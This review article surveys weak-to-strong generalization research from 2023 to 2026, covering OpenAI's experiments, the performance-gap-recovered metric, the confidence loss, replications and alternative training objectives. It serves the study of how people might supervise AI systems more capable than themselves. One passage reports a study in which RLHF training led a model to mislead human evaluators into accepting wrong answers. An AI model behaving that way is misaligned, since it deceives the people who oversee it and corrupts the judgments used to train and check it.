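# Weak-to-strong generalization after OpenAI's 2023 paper: replications, variants, theory and criticism, 2024 to 2026

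## What OpenAI's 2023 experiment did and found

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable AI model, trained on the flawed answers of a less capable one, becomes more accurate than that weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They worked at OpenAI, on a team the company had formed that July to study how people might control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In their experiments, they trained a large language model on labels from a much smaller one and measured how much of the large model's ability this training brought out. The small model stood in for a human supervisor, and the large model for a future AI system whose work its supervisors cannot reliably check.

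### Why human labels might stop working

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. This gives it a wide range of abilities but does not make it follow instructions or stick to a given task. In finetuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. Often each example carries a label, such as "this review is positive" or "this answer is wrong", and the training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the labels.

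Chat assistants usually get a further round called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers use those judgments to train a reward model. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a later study of weak-to-strong training, gives the standard definition: a reward model assigns a single number r(x, y) to a prompt x and a response y. The usual formula then turns two scores into a prediction about the rater:

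P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Developers then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

All of this depends on people being able to tell a good response from a bad one. Collin Burns, the lead author, explained how this could fail in a 2023 talk, also titled *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Anyone who reads code can check whether a few lines written by a coding assistant multiply a number by two. But if a future system writes a very large and complex program, the reader can no longer tell whether the program follows the instructions, whether the system's description of it is true, or whether it is safe to run. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, calls humans "weak supervisors"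 relative to such systems.

Some evidence suggests that this problem starts well before AI is superhuman. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people typically three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After RLHF the model was no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a set of reading questions and by 18.3% on programming problems. People with more time might have caught more errors, but a reward model trained on such judgments would learn to reward the wrong answers that people accepted.

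Nobody in 2023 could test the full problem directly, because that required a model broadly more capable than people and an independent way to grade it. Burns and colleagues instead used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman one. The correct answers are still available in this setup, so the experimenter can check what the large model learned. The experiment needs no human raters and works with any scored task and any pair of models.

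### The three steps

The procedure has three steps.

1. Create the weak supervisor. Finetune a small pretrained model on correct labels, then run it on examples it has not seen. Its predictions are the weak labels.
2. Train the strong student. Finetune a large pretrained model on the weak labels, mistakes included.
3. Train the strong ceiling. Finetune the same large model again from its pretrained state, this time on correct labels.

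For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, keeping related questions in the same half. They trained the weak supervisor on one half and used it to label the other. The labels were soft, meaning they were probabilities. If the weak supervisor gave a statement a 70% chance of being true, the strong model was trained to predict 70%. The strong model trained for two passes over the data. This basic method, which later papers call naive finetuning, doesn't indicate which labels are unreliable.

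The models were all base models from the GPT-4 family, which had only been pretrained, and they spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. None was the actual GPT-2 or GPT-3.5, so the paper's term "GPT-2-level" describes a model's ability.

The ceiling is a score measured from one training run on one set of correct labels. Burns's description of it in the talk, as the model trying its best, is fair with that qualification. A real supervisor of superhuman AI could not measure this ceiling, because they would have no correct labels to train the model on. Burns and colleagues admit that they checked students against the correct answers many times while developing their methods. To limit the effect on their results, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of development.

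One can argue either way about what should happen in step two. The student is trained to reproduce the weak supervisor's predictions, and with unlimited data a large enough student would reproduce them perfectly, including the errors. But a model that can already write complicated code can plausibly also judge whether code does what the user asked. The weak labels then only need to indicate which task the experimenter has in mind, and the student can do it with the ability it already has, without learning anything new from them. Researchers call this elicitation. Burns told the audience that his own intuitions conflicted. When he asked what GPT-4 would do after finetuning on a GPT-2-level model's predictions, one audience member guessed that it would get worse.

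### Performance gap recovered

A student's score means little by itself. Burns and colleagues therefore placed it on a scale between the weak supervisor and the ceiling, and called the result performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − weak score) ÷ (ceiling score − weak score)

A student that only matches its teacher gets 0, one that matches the ceiling gets 1 (or 100%), and one that does worse than its teacher gets a negative number.

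The paper's appendix includes an image experiment small enough to work by hand. The task was to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into a thousand categories. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an early neural network for image recognition. The students started from DINO, a family of image networks that learn from unlabeled pictures. Burns and colleagues froze the DINO networks and trained only a simple classifier on top of them, using AlexNet's guesses on 40,000 images as labels. They tested the result on another 10,000 images.

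AlexNet got 56.6% of the test images right. The student built on a DINO ResNet-50 reached 60.7%, and its ceiling was 63.7%, so it gained 4.1 of a possible 7.1 points, a PGR of about 58%. The student built on a stronger DINO network, ViT-B/8, reached 64.2%, a larger gain of 7.6 points. But its ceiling was 74.9%, so the possible gain was 18.3 points and the PGR was lower, at 41.5%.

The ViT student gained nearly twice as much accuracy as the ResNet student but has the lower PGR, 41.5% against 58%. It is also the better classifier, since its 64.2% accuracy slightly exceeds even the ResNet ceiling, which came from training on correct labels. PGR measures how much of a model's own potential the weak labels brought out, and the ViT student finished 10.7 points below its ceiling while the ResNet student finished 3.0 points below. That is a sensible thing to measure if the worry is untapped ability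 in very strong models. But it doesn't measure how good the student is, and a reader who sees only the two PGR figures will probably think the ResNet student is better.

The ratio is also more sensitive to small changes in accuracy when the gap is small. One point of accuracy changes PGR by 100 ÷ 18.3, or about 5.5 points, for the ViT student and by about 14 points for the ResNet student. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on Amazon reviews where the weak model scored 67.71% and the ceiling was 69.42%, so one point of accuracy changes PGR by 58 points. The naive student improved on its teacher by 0.9 points, which gives a PGR of 53%. That is higher than the ViT student's PGR, even though the ViT student improved by 7.6 points. A student trained on blended labels from three weak models scored about 4.5 points below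 the single teacher, which gives a PGR of about −263%.

PGR is meaningless when the weak model outscores the ceiling. If the teacher scores 70, the student 69 and the ceiling 68, the student has done worse than its teacher, yet its PGR is (69 − 70) ÷ (68 − 70), or +50%. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) found such cases, called PGR invalid for them and left their table cells blank. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) used accuracy instead because the differences in PGR between weak teachers were uninformative.

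PGR also doesn't compare the weak-to-strong student with a strong model trained directly on the correct labels used to train the weak supervisor. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds a second ratio for this, the error of the strong model trained directly on that small labeled set divided by the error of the student. If the ratio is below 1, direct training works better and using the weak teacher wasted computing time. The omission matters a good deal to anyone who hopes to save money on labels today, but less for testing the 2023 analogy, where the correct labels serve only to produce a supervisor with limited ability.

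Even for a fixed pair of networks, the PGR depends on the training recipe. Jeon and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with AlexNet and the same ViT-B/8 network. Their AlexNet scored a little lower and their ceiling was almost unchanged, but the naive student reached 66.83%, which raises the PGR from 41.5% to about 61%. They searched over learning rates and training lengths and averaged ten runs, while Burns and colleagues report a single learning rate and five passes over the data. These differences may explain the higher PGR, though nobody has isolated the cause. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) also improves on the original student's 64.2%, using a different training objective. The student still outperformed its supervisor in both repeats, and the original figure looks low.

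| Teacher and student | Weak | Student | Ceiling | Points gained | Gap | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to DINO ResNet-50, Burns and colleagues | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 57.8% |
| AlexNet to DINO ViT-B/8, Burns and colleagues | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 7.6 | 18.3 | 41.5% |
| AlexNet to DINO ViT-B/8, Jeon and colleagues | 54.90 | 66.83 | 74.49 | 11.93 | 19.59 | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen2.5-7B on Amazon reviews, Jeon and colleagues | 67.71 | 68.61 | 69.42 | 0.90 | 1.71 | 52.6% |

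### Naive finetuning on language, chess and preferences

The main experiments tested language models on three families of tasks, and PGR varied too much between them for a single figure to summarize the results.

The most encouraging results came from 22 public language datasets, which covered ethics, common sense, reading comprehension, science questions and sentiment. Burns and colleagues turned every dataset into a yes-or-no task. A multiple-choice question became several question-and-answer pairs, each either right or wrong. They balanced the two classes, so guessing would score 50%. Even with very weak supervisors and students that had many orders of magnitude more compute, the students recovered more than 20% of the gap. PGR rose with the size of the supervisor and of the student, and was often above 50% for the largest students.

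The second trend is hopeful because, if PGR grows as students get stronger, supervising very capable models might become less of a problem, at least on tasks like these. But the popular summary, that GPT-4 recovers about half of the gap under a GPT-2-level supervisor, is somewhat generous. For the smallest supervisor paired with the largest student, the median PGR across the datasets was only about 25%.

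The chess results showed the opposite pattern. Each puzzle gave the model the moves leading to a position, and the model had to produce the best next move. The weak supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and labeled another 50,000 for the student. These labels were hard, meaning they gave only the supervisor's most likely move and not its confidence. PGR could exceed 40% when student and supervisor were close in size, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. For any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew.

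The appendix also compares the chess students with the same models before finetuning, which makes the chess result look worse. Large models could already solve a fair number of puzzles without finetuning because their pretraining data included many games between strong players. In some cases, a student finetuned on a much weaker supervisor's labels did worse than the same model without finetuning. PGR can be positive even when this happens, because it is calculated from the performance of the student, its teacher and its ceiling, and doesn't include the model's performance before finetuning.

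ChatGPT reward modeling had the poorest results of the three tasks, and it is the closest to how companies train their assistants. The data were human comparisons between responses, from the collection OpenAI used for ChatGPT. OpenAI trained a strong model on a weak reward model's predictions of which response people would prefer. The performance gap recovered (PGR) was usually about 10% and almost never passed 20%, even when the two models were fairly close in compute. Using a larger strong model did not clearly improve it.

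One problem was that students learned their teachers' mistakes. When a student was much more capable than its teacher, its accuracy on the true preferences often rose at first and then dropped, well before it had gone through the training data once. Burns and colleagues measured the effect by using correct labels to pick the best moment to stop training. Compared with the end of training, this raised PGR by about 5 points on reward modeling and about 15 on the language tasks. A real supervisor could not do this, but it shows that students had recovered some of the missing performance during training and then lost it.

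On reward modeling, the 2023 paper concluded that plain RLHF "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models. The peer-reviewed version, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024), replaces "will likely" with "may". That seems the better reading, because the experiment measures only the reward model's accuracy and never uses one to train an assistant. The dataset is also proprietary, so outsiders cannot rerun the most important test. OpenAI did release code with a public preference dataset, but *Relating Misfit to Gain* leaves that dataset out of its experiments because the published results on it are extremely noisy and apparently no model does better than guessing.

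### Smaller steps and better preparation

Burns and colleagues then tried to improve on naive finetuning. Their most successful method on the language tasks was an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for keeping to its own predictions. It raised PGR to nearly 80% in the hardest pairing. They used two other methods for the tasks where naive finetuning had done worse.

For chess, OpenAI used bootstrapping, an idea older than the paper. Humans align a model only slightly smarter than themselves, use that model to align a somewhat smarter one, and so on. In the experiment, the smallest model labeled puzzles to train a slightly larger one, which then labeled a new set of 50,000 puzzles for the next size up. Each chain had two intermediate models before the final student, so it took three rounds of weak-to-strong training.

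Naive finetuning on chess recovered a good share of the gap between teacher and student when the gap was small, but very little when it was large. This suggests why bootstrapping, which replaces one large step with several small ones, should help, and it did. Accuracy kept climbing as the gap widened, instead of flattening as it had with naive finetuning, and the largest students benefited most.

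By the same reasoning, bootstrapping should help little on the language tasks and reward modeling, where PGR had not dropped as the gap widened. In preliminary runs, Burns and colleagues saw only small improvements on language and none on reward modeling. In the later ImageNet repeat by Jeon and colleagues, bootstrapping reached 65.72%, about a point below the naive student. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) describes a chain from a weak model through GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o mini. The intermediate step gave the strong model some protection against lost accuracy but still passed on too many of the weak model's faults. The evidence for bootstrapping therefore comes mainly from chess, where PGR did drop under naive finetuning as the gap widened, and smaller steps helped.

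For reward modeling, the remedy was an extra round of training before the strong model was trained on the weak labels. A base model is trained to predict text, and the question of which of two responses a person would prefer may not correspond to anything prominent in its internal workings. Burns and colleagues therefore first finetuned the strong model to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, a step they call generative finetuning. They discarded the human preferences and kept every response, including those that raters had ranked worst, so the model got no direct information about which responses people liked. They then trained the model on the weak supervisor's preference labels.

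This extra preparation also improves a model trained on correct labels, so comparing against the old ceiling would have overstated the gain. Burns and colleagues gave the ceiling model the same preparation, and PGR still rose by roughly 10 to 20 points. It also rose when they prepared the weak supervisors in the same way. Generative finetuning and the cheating stopping rule together brought reward modeling to a PGR of 30 to 40%, in the range of the other two task families, but PGR is lower without that rule. Some of the responses came from humans or stronger models, so they may also have leaked information to the student about what a good answer looks like.

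### What Burns and colleagues conceded

Burns and colleagues describe two ways in which the analogy may make the results look too good. The first, which they call imitation saliency, is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what humans say, so they may copy human errors more readily than today's strong models copy those of weak models. The second is pretraining leakage. GPT-4's training text very likently contained human answers to questions like the ones in the tests, whereas superhuman abilities may never appear in any text and may be harder to draw out. The ImageNet experiment was a first check on leakage, since the DINO networks had never seen a category label, and the students there still beat AlexNet. Burns and colleagues write that "None of our methods work consistently in all settings", and they present the methods as proofs of concept that they do not recommend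 deploying.

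## The confidence loss, its replication and later training objectives

Naive finetuning trains a student to reproduce its teacher's labels, including the wrong ones. Most other methods that researchers have tried aim to keep the student from learning the wrong labels. Some change the loss, the number that training minimizes, and others change which labels the student trains on. The best known of these methods is the auxiliary confidence loss from the 2023 paper.

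### How students pick up their teachers' mistakes

Overfitting normally means that a model has memorized its training examples, which usually takes several passes over the same data. But if a teacher keeps making the same kind of mistake, a weak-to-strong student can learn the pattern without memorizing any examples and repeat it on questions it has never seen. This is how accuracy on reward modeling could fall before the student had finished its first pass. Burns and colleagues found that accuracy usually kept rising to the end when student and teacher were close in ability.

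Using correct labels to choose when to stop training raised PGR on the language tasks by about 15 points. That figure may be a slight overestimate, since the best of many noisy measurements is partly luck. A real supervisor doesn't have the correct labels, but can stop when the student's agreement with the weak labels on held-out examples peaks. Burns and colleagues did this in their language experiments and recovered only about a third of the gain, ending about 10 points below the result with correct labels. This makes sense, because a student that has just learned to copy the supervisor's mistakes scores better by this measure.

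*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes the same rise and fall in a much smaller network. With 75 weakly labeled examples, the student fit all of them but was hardly more accurate than its teacher. With 2,000, it was more accurate than the teacher. With 20,000, it improved early in training and then got worse. More weakly labeled data makes the student less likely to memorize individual examples, but also gives it more chances to learn the teacher's recurring errors.

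Burns and colleagues also measured how often student and teacher gave the same answer on test questions. Suppose a teacher gets 70 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right. A perfect student would agree with it on only those 70, so a student that agrees on 80 must share at least 10 of its mistakes. Under naive finetuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy in language, chess and reward modeling, which means the students were copying some of the teacher's errors.

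On the language tasks, larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them. This is compatible with the finding that accuracy drops when the student is much more capable than its teacher, because a larger student starts with more correct knowledge and can lose more accuracy while copying fewer mistakes. Burns and colleagues suspect that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. When they simulated different kinds of teacher error, naive finetuning worked better with errors that were harder to imitate.

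### How the confidence loss works

The confidence loss mixes the student's own opinion into the label:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, f_w) + α · CE(f, f̂_t)

Here f is the probability that the student gives to "yes", and f_w is the weak label. f̂_t is the student's hardened prediction, which is f rounded to 1 if it is above a threshold t and to 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which is smallest when the prediction equals the target. The weight α sets how much the student's own prediction counts, and setting α = 0 gives naive finetuning.

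Both terms score the same prediction, so they combine into a single term with a blended target:

L = CE(f, (1 − α) · f_w + α · f̂_t)

Suppose the teacher gives a statement a 70% chance of being true, the student gives it 40%, and the student's hardened answer is 0. Naive finetuning has a target of 0.7, so it pushes the student's prediction up. At α = 0.5 the target is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35, which is below 0.4, so training pushes the prediction down. At α = 0.75 the target is 0.175 and the downward push is stronger. The push on the student's log-odds equals the target minus the prediction, which is +0.3 under naive finetuning, −0.05 at α = 0.5 and −0.225 at α = 0.75.

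At α = 0.5, a very confident teacher can still raise the student's prediction: a weak label of 0.95 would give a target of 0.475, and the prediction would move up. At α = 0.75, the same label would give a target of about 0.24, and the prediction would move down. When the student's hardened answer is 0, no weak label can raise the target above 0.25 at this α.

That would be a bad rule at the start of training, when a base model may not yet have learned what the task is. Burns and colleagues therefore started α at 0 and raised it steadily over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. In the example, the push changes direction when α passes about 0.43. Before then, the student mostly learns from the teacher what the task is, and afterwards training increasingly reinforces the student's own answers.

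The threshold prevents a different problem, in which a student that leans toward "no" on every question gets a hardened answer of 0 each time and the loss reinforces that lean. Burns and colleagues set t separately for each batch of examples so that exactly half of the student's predictions were above it. They could use half because they had balanced the datasets. For other datasets, they recommend estimating the proportion from the weak labels. Balancing the predictions this way made little difference in most pairings but helped a great deal in a few. It is practical only when there are few possible answers, so this version of the loss is not easily applied to tasks such as writing text.

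The confidence loss combines existing ideas. Burns and colleagues call it closely related to entropy minimization, a 2004 method by Grandvalet and Bengio that trains a classifier to be confident on unlabeled examples. They also compare the loss to self-training, in which a model trains on labels it generated itself. The blended target resembles a 2014 method by Reed and colleagues for learning from noisy labels.

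### What the loss achieved at OpenAI

With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR across the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student came close to its ceiling even with the smallest teachers. For smaller students the loss did slightly worse than naive finetuning, probably because their own predictions are less accurate and mixing them into the labels adds errors. But only the largest students were trained with α = 0.75, so the published comparison doesn't separate the effect of student size from that of a higher α.

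How often students agreed with their teachers suggests that the confidence loss works for the intended reason. Students trained with it agreed with their teachers less, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. In a few of the best cases, a student matched the correct answers more often than it matched the labels it had trained on. The loss also reduced overfitting. When the gap between teacher and student was large, using correct labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training raised PGR by about 15 points under naive finetuning, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss.

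On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues also prompted the student with five weakly labeled examples instead of finetuning it. For the largest students, this matched or beat naive finetuning, though finetuning with the confidence loss generally did better. A few noisy examples were thus often enough for the largest models, which fits the view that the weak labels mostly identify the task.

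Many other methods brought no significant gain in preliminary runs, including stronger weight decay (which keeps a model's parameters small), averaging the model's parameters over training, training on rephrased questions and a loss designed for noisy labels. Training only on the 5% to 20% of labels that the teacher was most sure about helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping once they reached 70% to 80%. Burns and colleagues had not tuned these methods carefully and warn that some may still work. When researchers try so many methods, the best one may have won partly by luck, but that concern is weaker here because they held out GPT-4 and about half of the datasets.

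### EleutherAI's replication with open models

The research group EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student. It used 25 datasets: OpenAI's 22, another version of one of them, and two more. On four of these, the teacher, student and ceiling scores were all almost perfect, which left no gap to recover. Three of the four contain questions about ethics, and near-perfect scores from such a small model are odd and may mean that something in the data gives the answer away.

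PGR was positive on all 21 remaining datasets. EleutherAI calculated it from ROC AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen "yes" example above a randomly chosen "no" example, so the values aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's accuracy-based ones. EleutherAI also used the confidence loss by default. Still, a different team using different models from two developers has produced good evidence for the basic effect.

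The evidence for the confidence loss is weaker. The loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. If the two were equally likely to win on each dataset, it would win 16 or more only about 1.3% of the time. But EleutherAI used two tests that also consider the size of each difference, and neither result was significant at the usual .05 level. A paired t-test gave p = .135 and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test gave p = .079, both one-sided. On some of the other five datasets, cross-entropy must therefore have won by a large margin compared with the confidence loss's typical win. EleutherAI concludes that the confidence loss may have a small positive effect at this scale.

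EleutherAI's result doesn't contradict OpenAI's, because the replication didn't test a gap between teacher and student as large as the one where OpenAI saw the large improvement. EleutherAI's student had 16 times as many parameters as its teacher, which means 256 times the training compute if, as EleutherAI assumed, compute grows with the square of model size. OpenAI's models spanned a factor of ten million in compute. EleutherAI estimated where its two models would fall on OpenAI's graph and found that the confidence loss made little difference at that point in OpenAI's results too.

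Even this placement is a guess, because OpenAI gave the compute of its models only as a fraction of GPT-4's, and EleutherAI had to assume that GPT-4 has about two trillion parameters. OpenAI also listed its 22 datasets but replaced their names with shuffled numbers in the graphs, citing confidentiality. A researcher who finds that the loss fails on one dataset therefore can't tell whether it also failed there for OpenAI. Researchers can still test the idea on open models with an equally wide gap, but they can't check OpenAI's original numbers.

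EleutherAI tried several other ways to rely more on the student's own knowledge. In one, the trained student relabeled its own training data, and a fresh copy of the model trained on the new labels. If the student is more accurate than its teacher, its labels should be better than the teacher's, and even a copy that imitated them perfectly would do no worse than the first student. Two rounds did not consistently improve results. Neither did an entropy penalty, which uses the student's unrounded prediction in place of the hardened one, or training only on the examples the student was unsure about.

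The last group of experiments used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. EleutherAI trained probes on the pretrained Llama model's activity to predict the weak labels, hoping they would learn the true pattern without the teacher's quirks. It then used the probes directly as classifiers, to produce new labels, and to filter out the 10% of examples where probe and teacher disagreed most. All three methods generally did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training, though they occasionally beat it on individual datasets.

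EleutherAI suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. That is possible, but a student could finish below its ceiling either because the weak labels failed to bring out some of its knowledge or because the ceiling model learned something new from the correct labels. EleutherAI's safer conclusion is that anyone who relied on weak-to-strong training would need some trustworthy answers to check whether it had worked, because results varied so much between datasets.

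Other direct replications are harder to find. OpenAI's public code includes the confidence loss, and SourceForge's *Weak-to-Strong* describes the code's results as qualitatively similar to the paper's. *Getting started with AI alignment research*, a guide for beginners, warns that the code is not straightforward to run.

*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* used GPT models that outsiders can finetune only through OpenAI's service, which doesn't allow a custom loss. As a substitute for the confidence loss, the researchers included every training question twice, once with the weak teacher's answer and once with the strong model's own. This preserved accuracy, but the strong model learned less of the style that the teacher was supposed to pass on. The result suggests a limit to the whole approach. Reinforcing the strong model's own answers helps when the teacher's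 labels only point to something the model already knows, but hinders learning when the teacher has something new to pass on.

### Reverse KL and other divergences

The confidence loss changes the target. Another approach keeps the weak label as the target and changes how the loss measures the student's distance from it. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which depends on the order in which one compares the two models. If w is the teacher's probability for each possible answer and s is the student's, then

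forward KL = Σ w · log(w / s)

reverse KL = Σ s · log(s / w)

Ordinary cross-entropy training is equivalent to minimizing forward KL, because the two differ only by a term that doesn't depend on the student. Forward KL weights each answer by the teacher's probability, so the student is penalized for giving low probability to any answer that the teacher rates as likely. With reverse KL, the weights are the student's own probabilities, so answers that the student already rates as unlikely have little effect on the loss. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* that reverse KL suits a weak teacher, whose low probabilities are mostly noise.

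Their argument is easiest to see with many possible answers, but their experiments have only two. With two answers, forward and reverse KL are both smallest when the student matches the weak label, but they differ in how strongly they push a student that doesn't yet match it. Suppose the weak label is again 0.7. If the student gives a probability of 0.4, both losses push its log-odds up with a strength of about 0.30. If the student is nearly certain of the other answer and gives 0.02, forward KL pushes with a strength of 0.68 and reverse KL with only 0.09, about a seventh as much. So reverse KL, like the confidence loss, lets a confident student keep its prediction, and it needs no threshold and no knowledge of how many answers should be "yes".

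Yao and colleagues tested this on reward modeling, the task on which OpenAI's students had done worst, using two public preference datasets, one about harmless responses and one about helpful ones. They used four sizes of GPT-2 and trained each student for one pass over 4,000 weakly labeled examples, with three runs per setting. Reverse KL beat forward KL in all 12 settings. Reverse cross-entropy, a closely related loss, matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of 12. Pythia, another family of small models, showed similar trends. On the harmlessness data, the confidence loss gave a modest improvement, and it worked better combined with reverse cross-entropy than with ordinary cross-entropy.

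The result held in all twelve cases, but the largest model tested was GPT-2-XL, from 2019. Yao and colleagues say that the advantage may not carry over to larger models, and that reverse KL could make results worse when the teacher is confidently wrong. They also prove that, under strong assumptions, a student trained with reverse KL beats its teacher by at least the amount they disagree, which is part of the theory of misfit.

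Forward and reverse KL both belong to a family called f-divergences. Each f-divergence is defined by a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and measures the distance between distributions P and Q as the average of f(P/Q) under Q. Taking f(x) = x ln x gives forward KL, −ln x gives reverse KL, and 1 − √x gives the squared Hellinger distance, which has an upper limit even when a label is badly wrong. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, compared six f-divergences with cross-entropy on the same two kinds of preference data, again with GPT-2 models.

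The choice of loss made little difference when the weak labels were unchanged, though reverse KL and Jeffreys divergence (the sum of forward and reverse KL) were somewhat more likely to beat cross-entropy. The differences grew when the researchers flipped some of the labels, for example turning 0.7 into 0.3. With 10% to 40% of the labels flipped, Hellinger distance was the most robust, sometimes beating the next best loss by as much as 3 points. Adding the confidence term made Hellinger distance's advantage much smaller.

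But a weak teacher's mistakes, unlike flipped labels, cluster on particular kinds of questions, which is why a student can learn them. Burns and colleagues make the same distinction, and the noisy-label loss they tried didn't help. The Hellinger result is therefore better evidence of robustness to added noise than of robustness to a teacher's systematic errors.

The results with half of the labels flipped are even less informative, because if the flipped examples are a random half, a yes-or-no label carries no information about the right answer. The Pearson χ² and Jensen–Shannon divergences each did worse than cross-entropy in 2 of 12 settings, although Yao and colleagues, who report these results, write that both consistently beat it by at least a point. On the harmlessness data, every loss function did worse than guessing.

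*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) mixes ordinary and reverse cross-entropy according to the teacher's confidence on each example. Confidence runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for certainty, and a weak label of 0.7 scores about 0.12.

### The losses side by side

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) provides the most useful comparison of the losses. The paper reports training Qwen-14B, a model much larger than GPT-2, with two teachers on three of OpenAI's language datasets: SciQ (science questions), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and CosmosQA (questions that need common sense). The comparison includes two losses not yet discussed. The product loss, which Burns and colleagues had tried and put aside, sets the target by multiplying the teacher's and student's probabilities. The adaptive loss, from work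 on image models, adjusts the balance between the teacher's labels and the student's own.

PGR in percent, with a simple average in the last column:

| Method | GPT-2 teacher: SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B teacher: SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | 46.0 | 3.9 | 21.4 | 44.8 | 17.6 | 21.2 | 25.8 |
| Confidence loss | 61.0 | −10.8 | 27.5 | 59.4 | 32.9 | 20.9 | 31.8 |
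| Product loss | 58.9 | −15.6 | 27.6 | 58.3 | 32.3 | 36.1 | 32.9 |
| Adaptive loss | 32.4 | −8.3 | 2.7 | 60.4 | 26.1 | 9.4 | 20.5 |
| Reverse KL | 48.1 | 5.5 | 30.7 | 50.0 | 33.7 | 31.4 | 33.2 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 53.3 | 3.6 | 21.2 | 52.1 | 40.1 | 25.6 | 32.7 |
| Selective training | 64.8 | 14.9 | 35.2 | 70.8 | 40.7 | 44.6 | 45.2 |

The confidence loss beat naive finetuning in four of the six settings, roughly tied in one and failed badly in one. On BoolQ with the GPT-2 teacher, the student reached 62.2% accuracy, below its teacher's 64.9%. The average improvement of 6 points is useful but much smaller than a jump from 25% to 80%. The product loss, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon performed similarly, with all four averages within 1.5 points of each other. Without error bars, one can't rank the four losses on this evidence.

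Reverse KL did beat naive finetuning in every setting. The confidence loss gained more on SciQ, but it is a riskier choice for someone who can't check the result. Later work doesn't always use the confidence loss, even as a baseline. Wen, Qiu and colleagues didn't include it among the four earlier methods they tuned by hand in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.

### Choosing which weak labels to use

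Lang and colleagues' selective training did best in all six settings. It replaces the weak label with the student's own answer when the student probably already knows the answer. The confidence loss does something similar, but it relies on the student's confidence being a good sign of knowledge. Lang and colleagues instead train a classifier to judge whether the student knows the answer.

The strong model first answers questions from ARC, a collection of school science questions with known answers. Each question gets the label "I know" if the model answers it correctly and "I don't know" otherwise, and the model learns to predict that label. The result is P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer. P(IK) was 99.6% for a SciQ item that suggested cancer as the disease that occurs when the cell cycle is no longer regulated. It was 13.4% for another item that suggested "acid snow"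 as the product of nitrogen and sulfur oxides dissolving in rain.

For the weak-to-strong data, the student trains on its own answer wherever P(IK) is above 0.8. Elsewhere it trains on a mix of 90% of the original weak label and 10% of a batch average that gives more weight to questions the model treats as similar. The averaging is meant to correct stray mistakes, on the assumption that similar questions tend to have the same answer.

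Only part of the improvement comes from selection. With the Qwen-1.8B teacher, adjusting the labels by their neighbors, without a P(IK) classifier, raised PGR from 45% to 63% on SciQ and from 18% to 31% on BoolQ, but had no effect on CosmosQA. Training the classifier alongside the student without using it to choose labels also helped, with PGR reaching 64% on SciQ, 33% on BoolQ and 30% on CosmosQA. This training uses correct ARC answers, which the other methods in the table don't use. Selection seems to add a further gain, most clearly on CosmosQA, where the full method reached 45%.

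Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, judge the teacher instead of the student. They train a small network to predict whether the teacher's answer is correct from the teacher's internal activity as it finishes that answer. They train the network on a dataset with known answers, then use it to score the teacher's answers on a different dataset. The student trains only on the highest-scoring answers. On multiple-choice questions, about 98% of the selected answers were correct.

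Students trained on the filtered labels did about as well as students trained on the same number of correct labels. Of eight multiple-choice settings, five showed no statistically significant difference, and the students trained on filtered labels did better in one and worse in two. In the OLMo 2 pairing with the widest gap between teacher and student, a teacher with 43.1% accuracy supervised a 13-billion-parameter student. The student reached 74.7% accuracy when trained on randomly chosen weak labels, 80.9% on filtered ones and 81.2% on correct ones.

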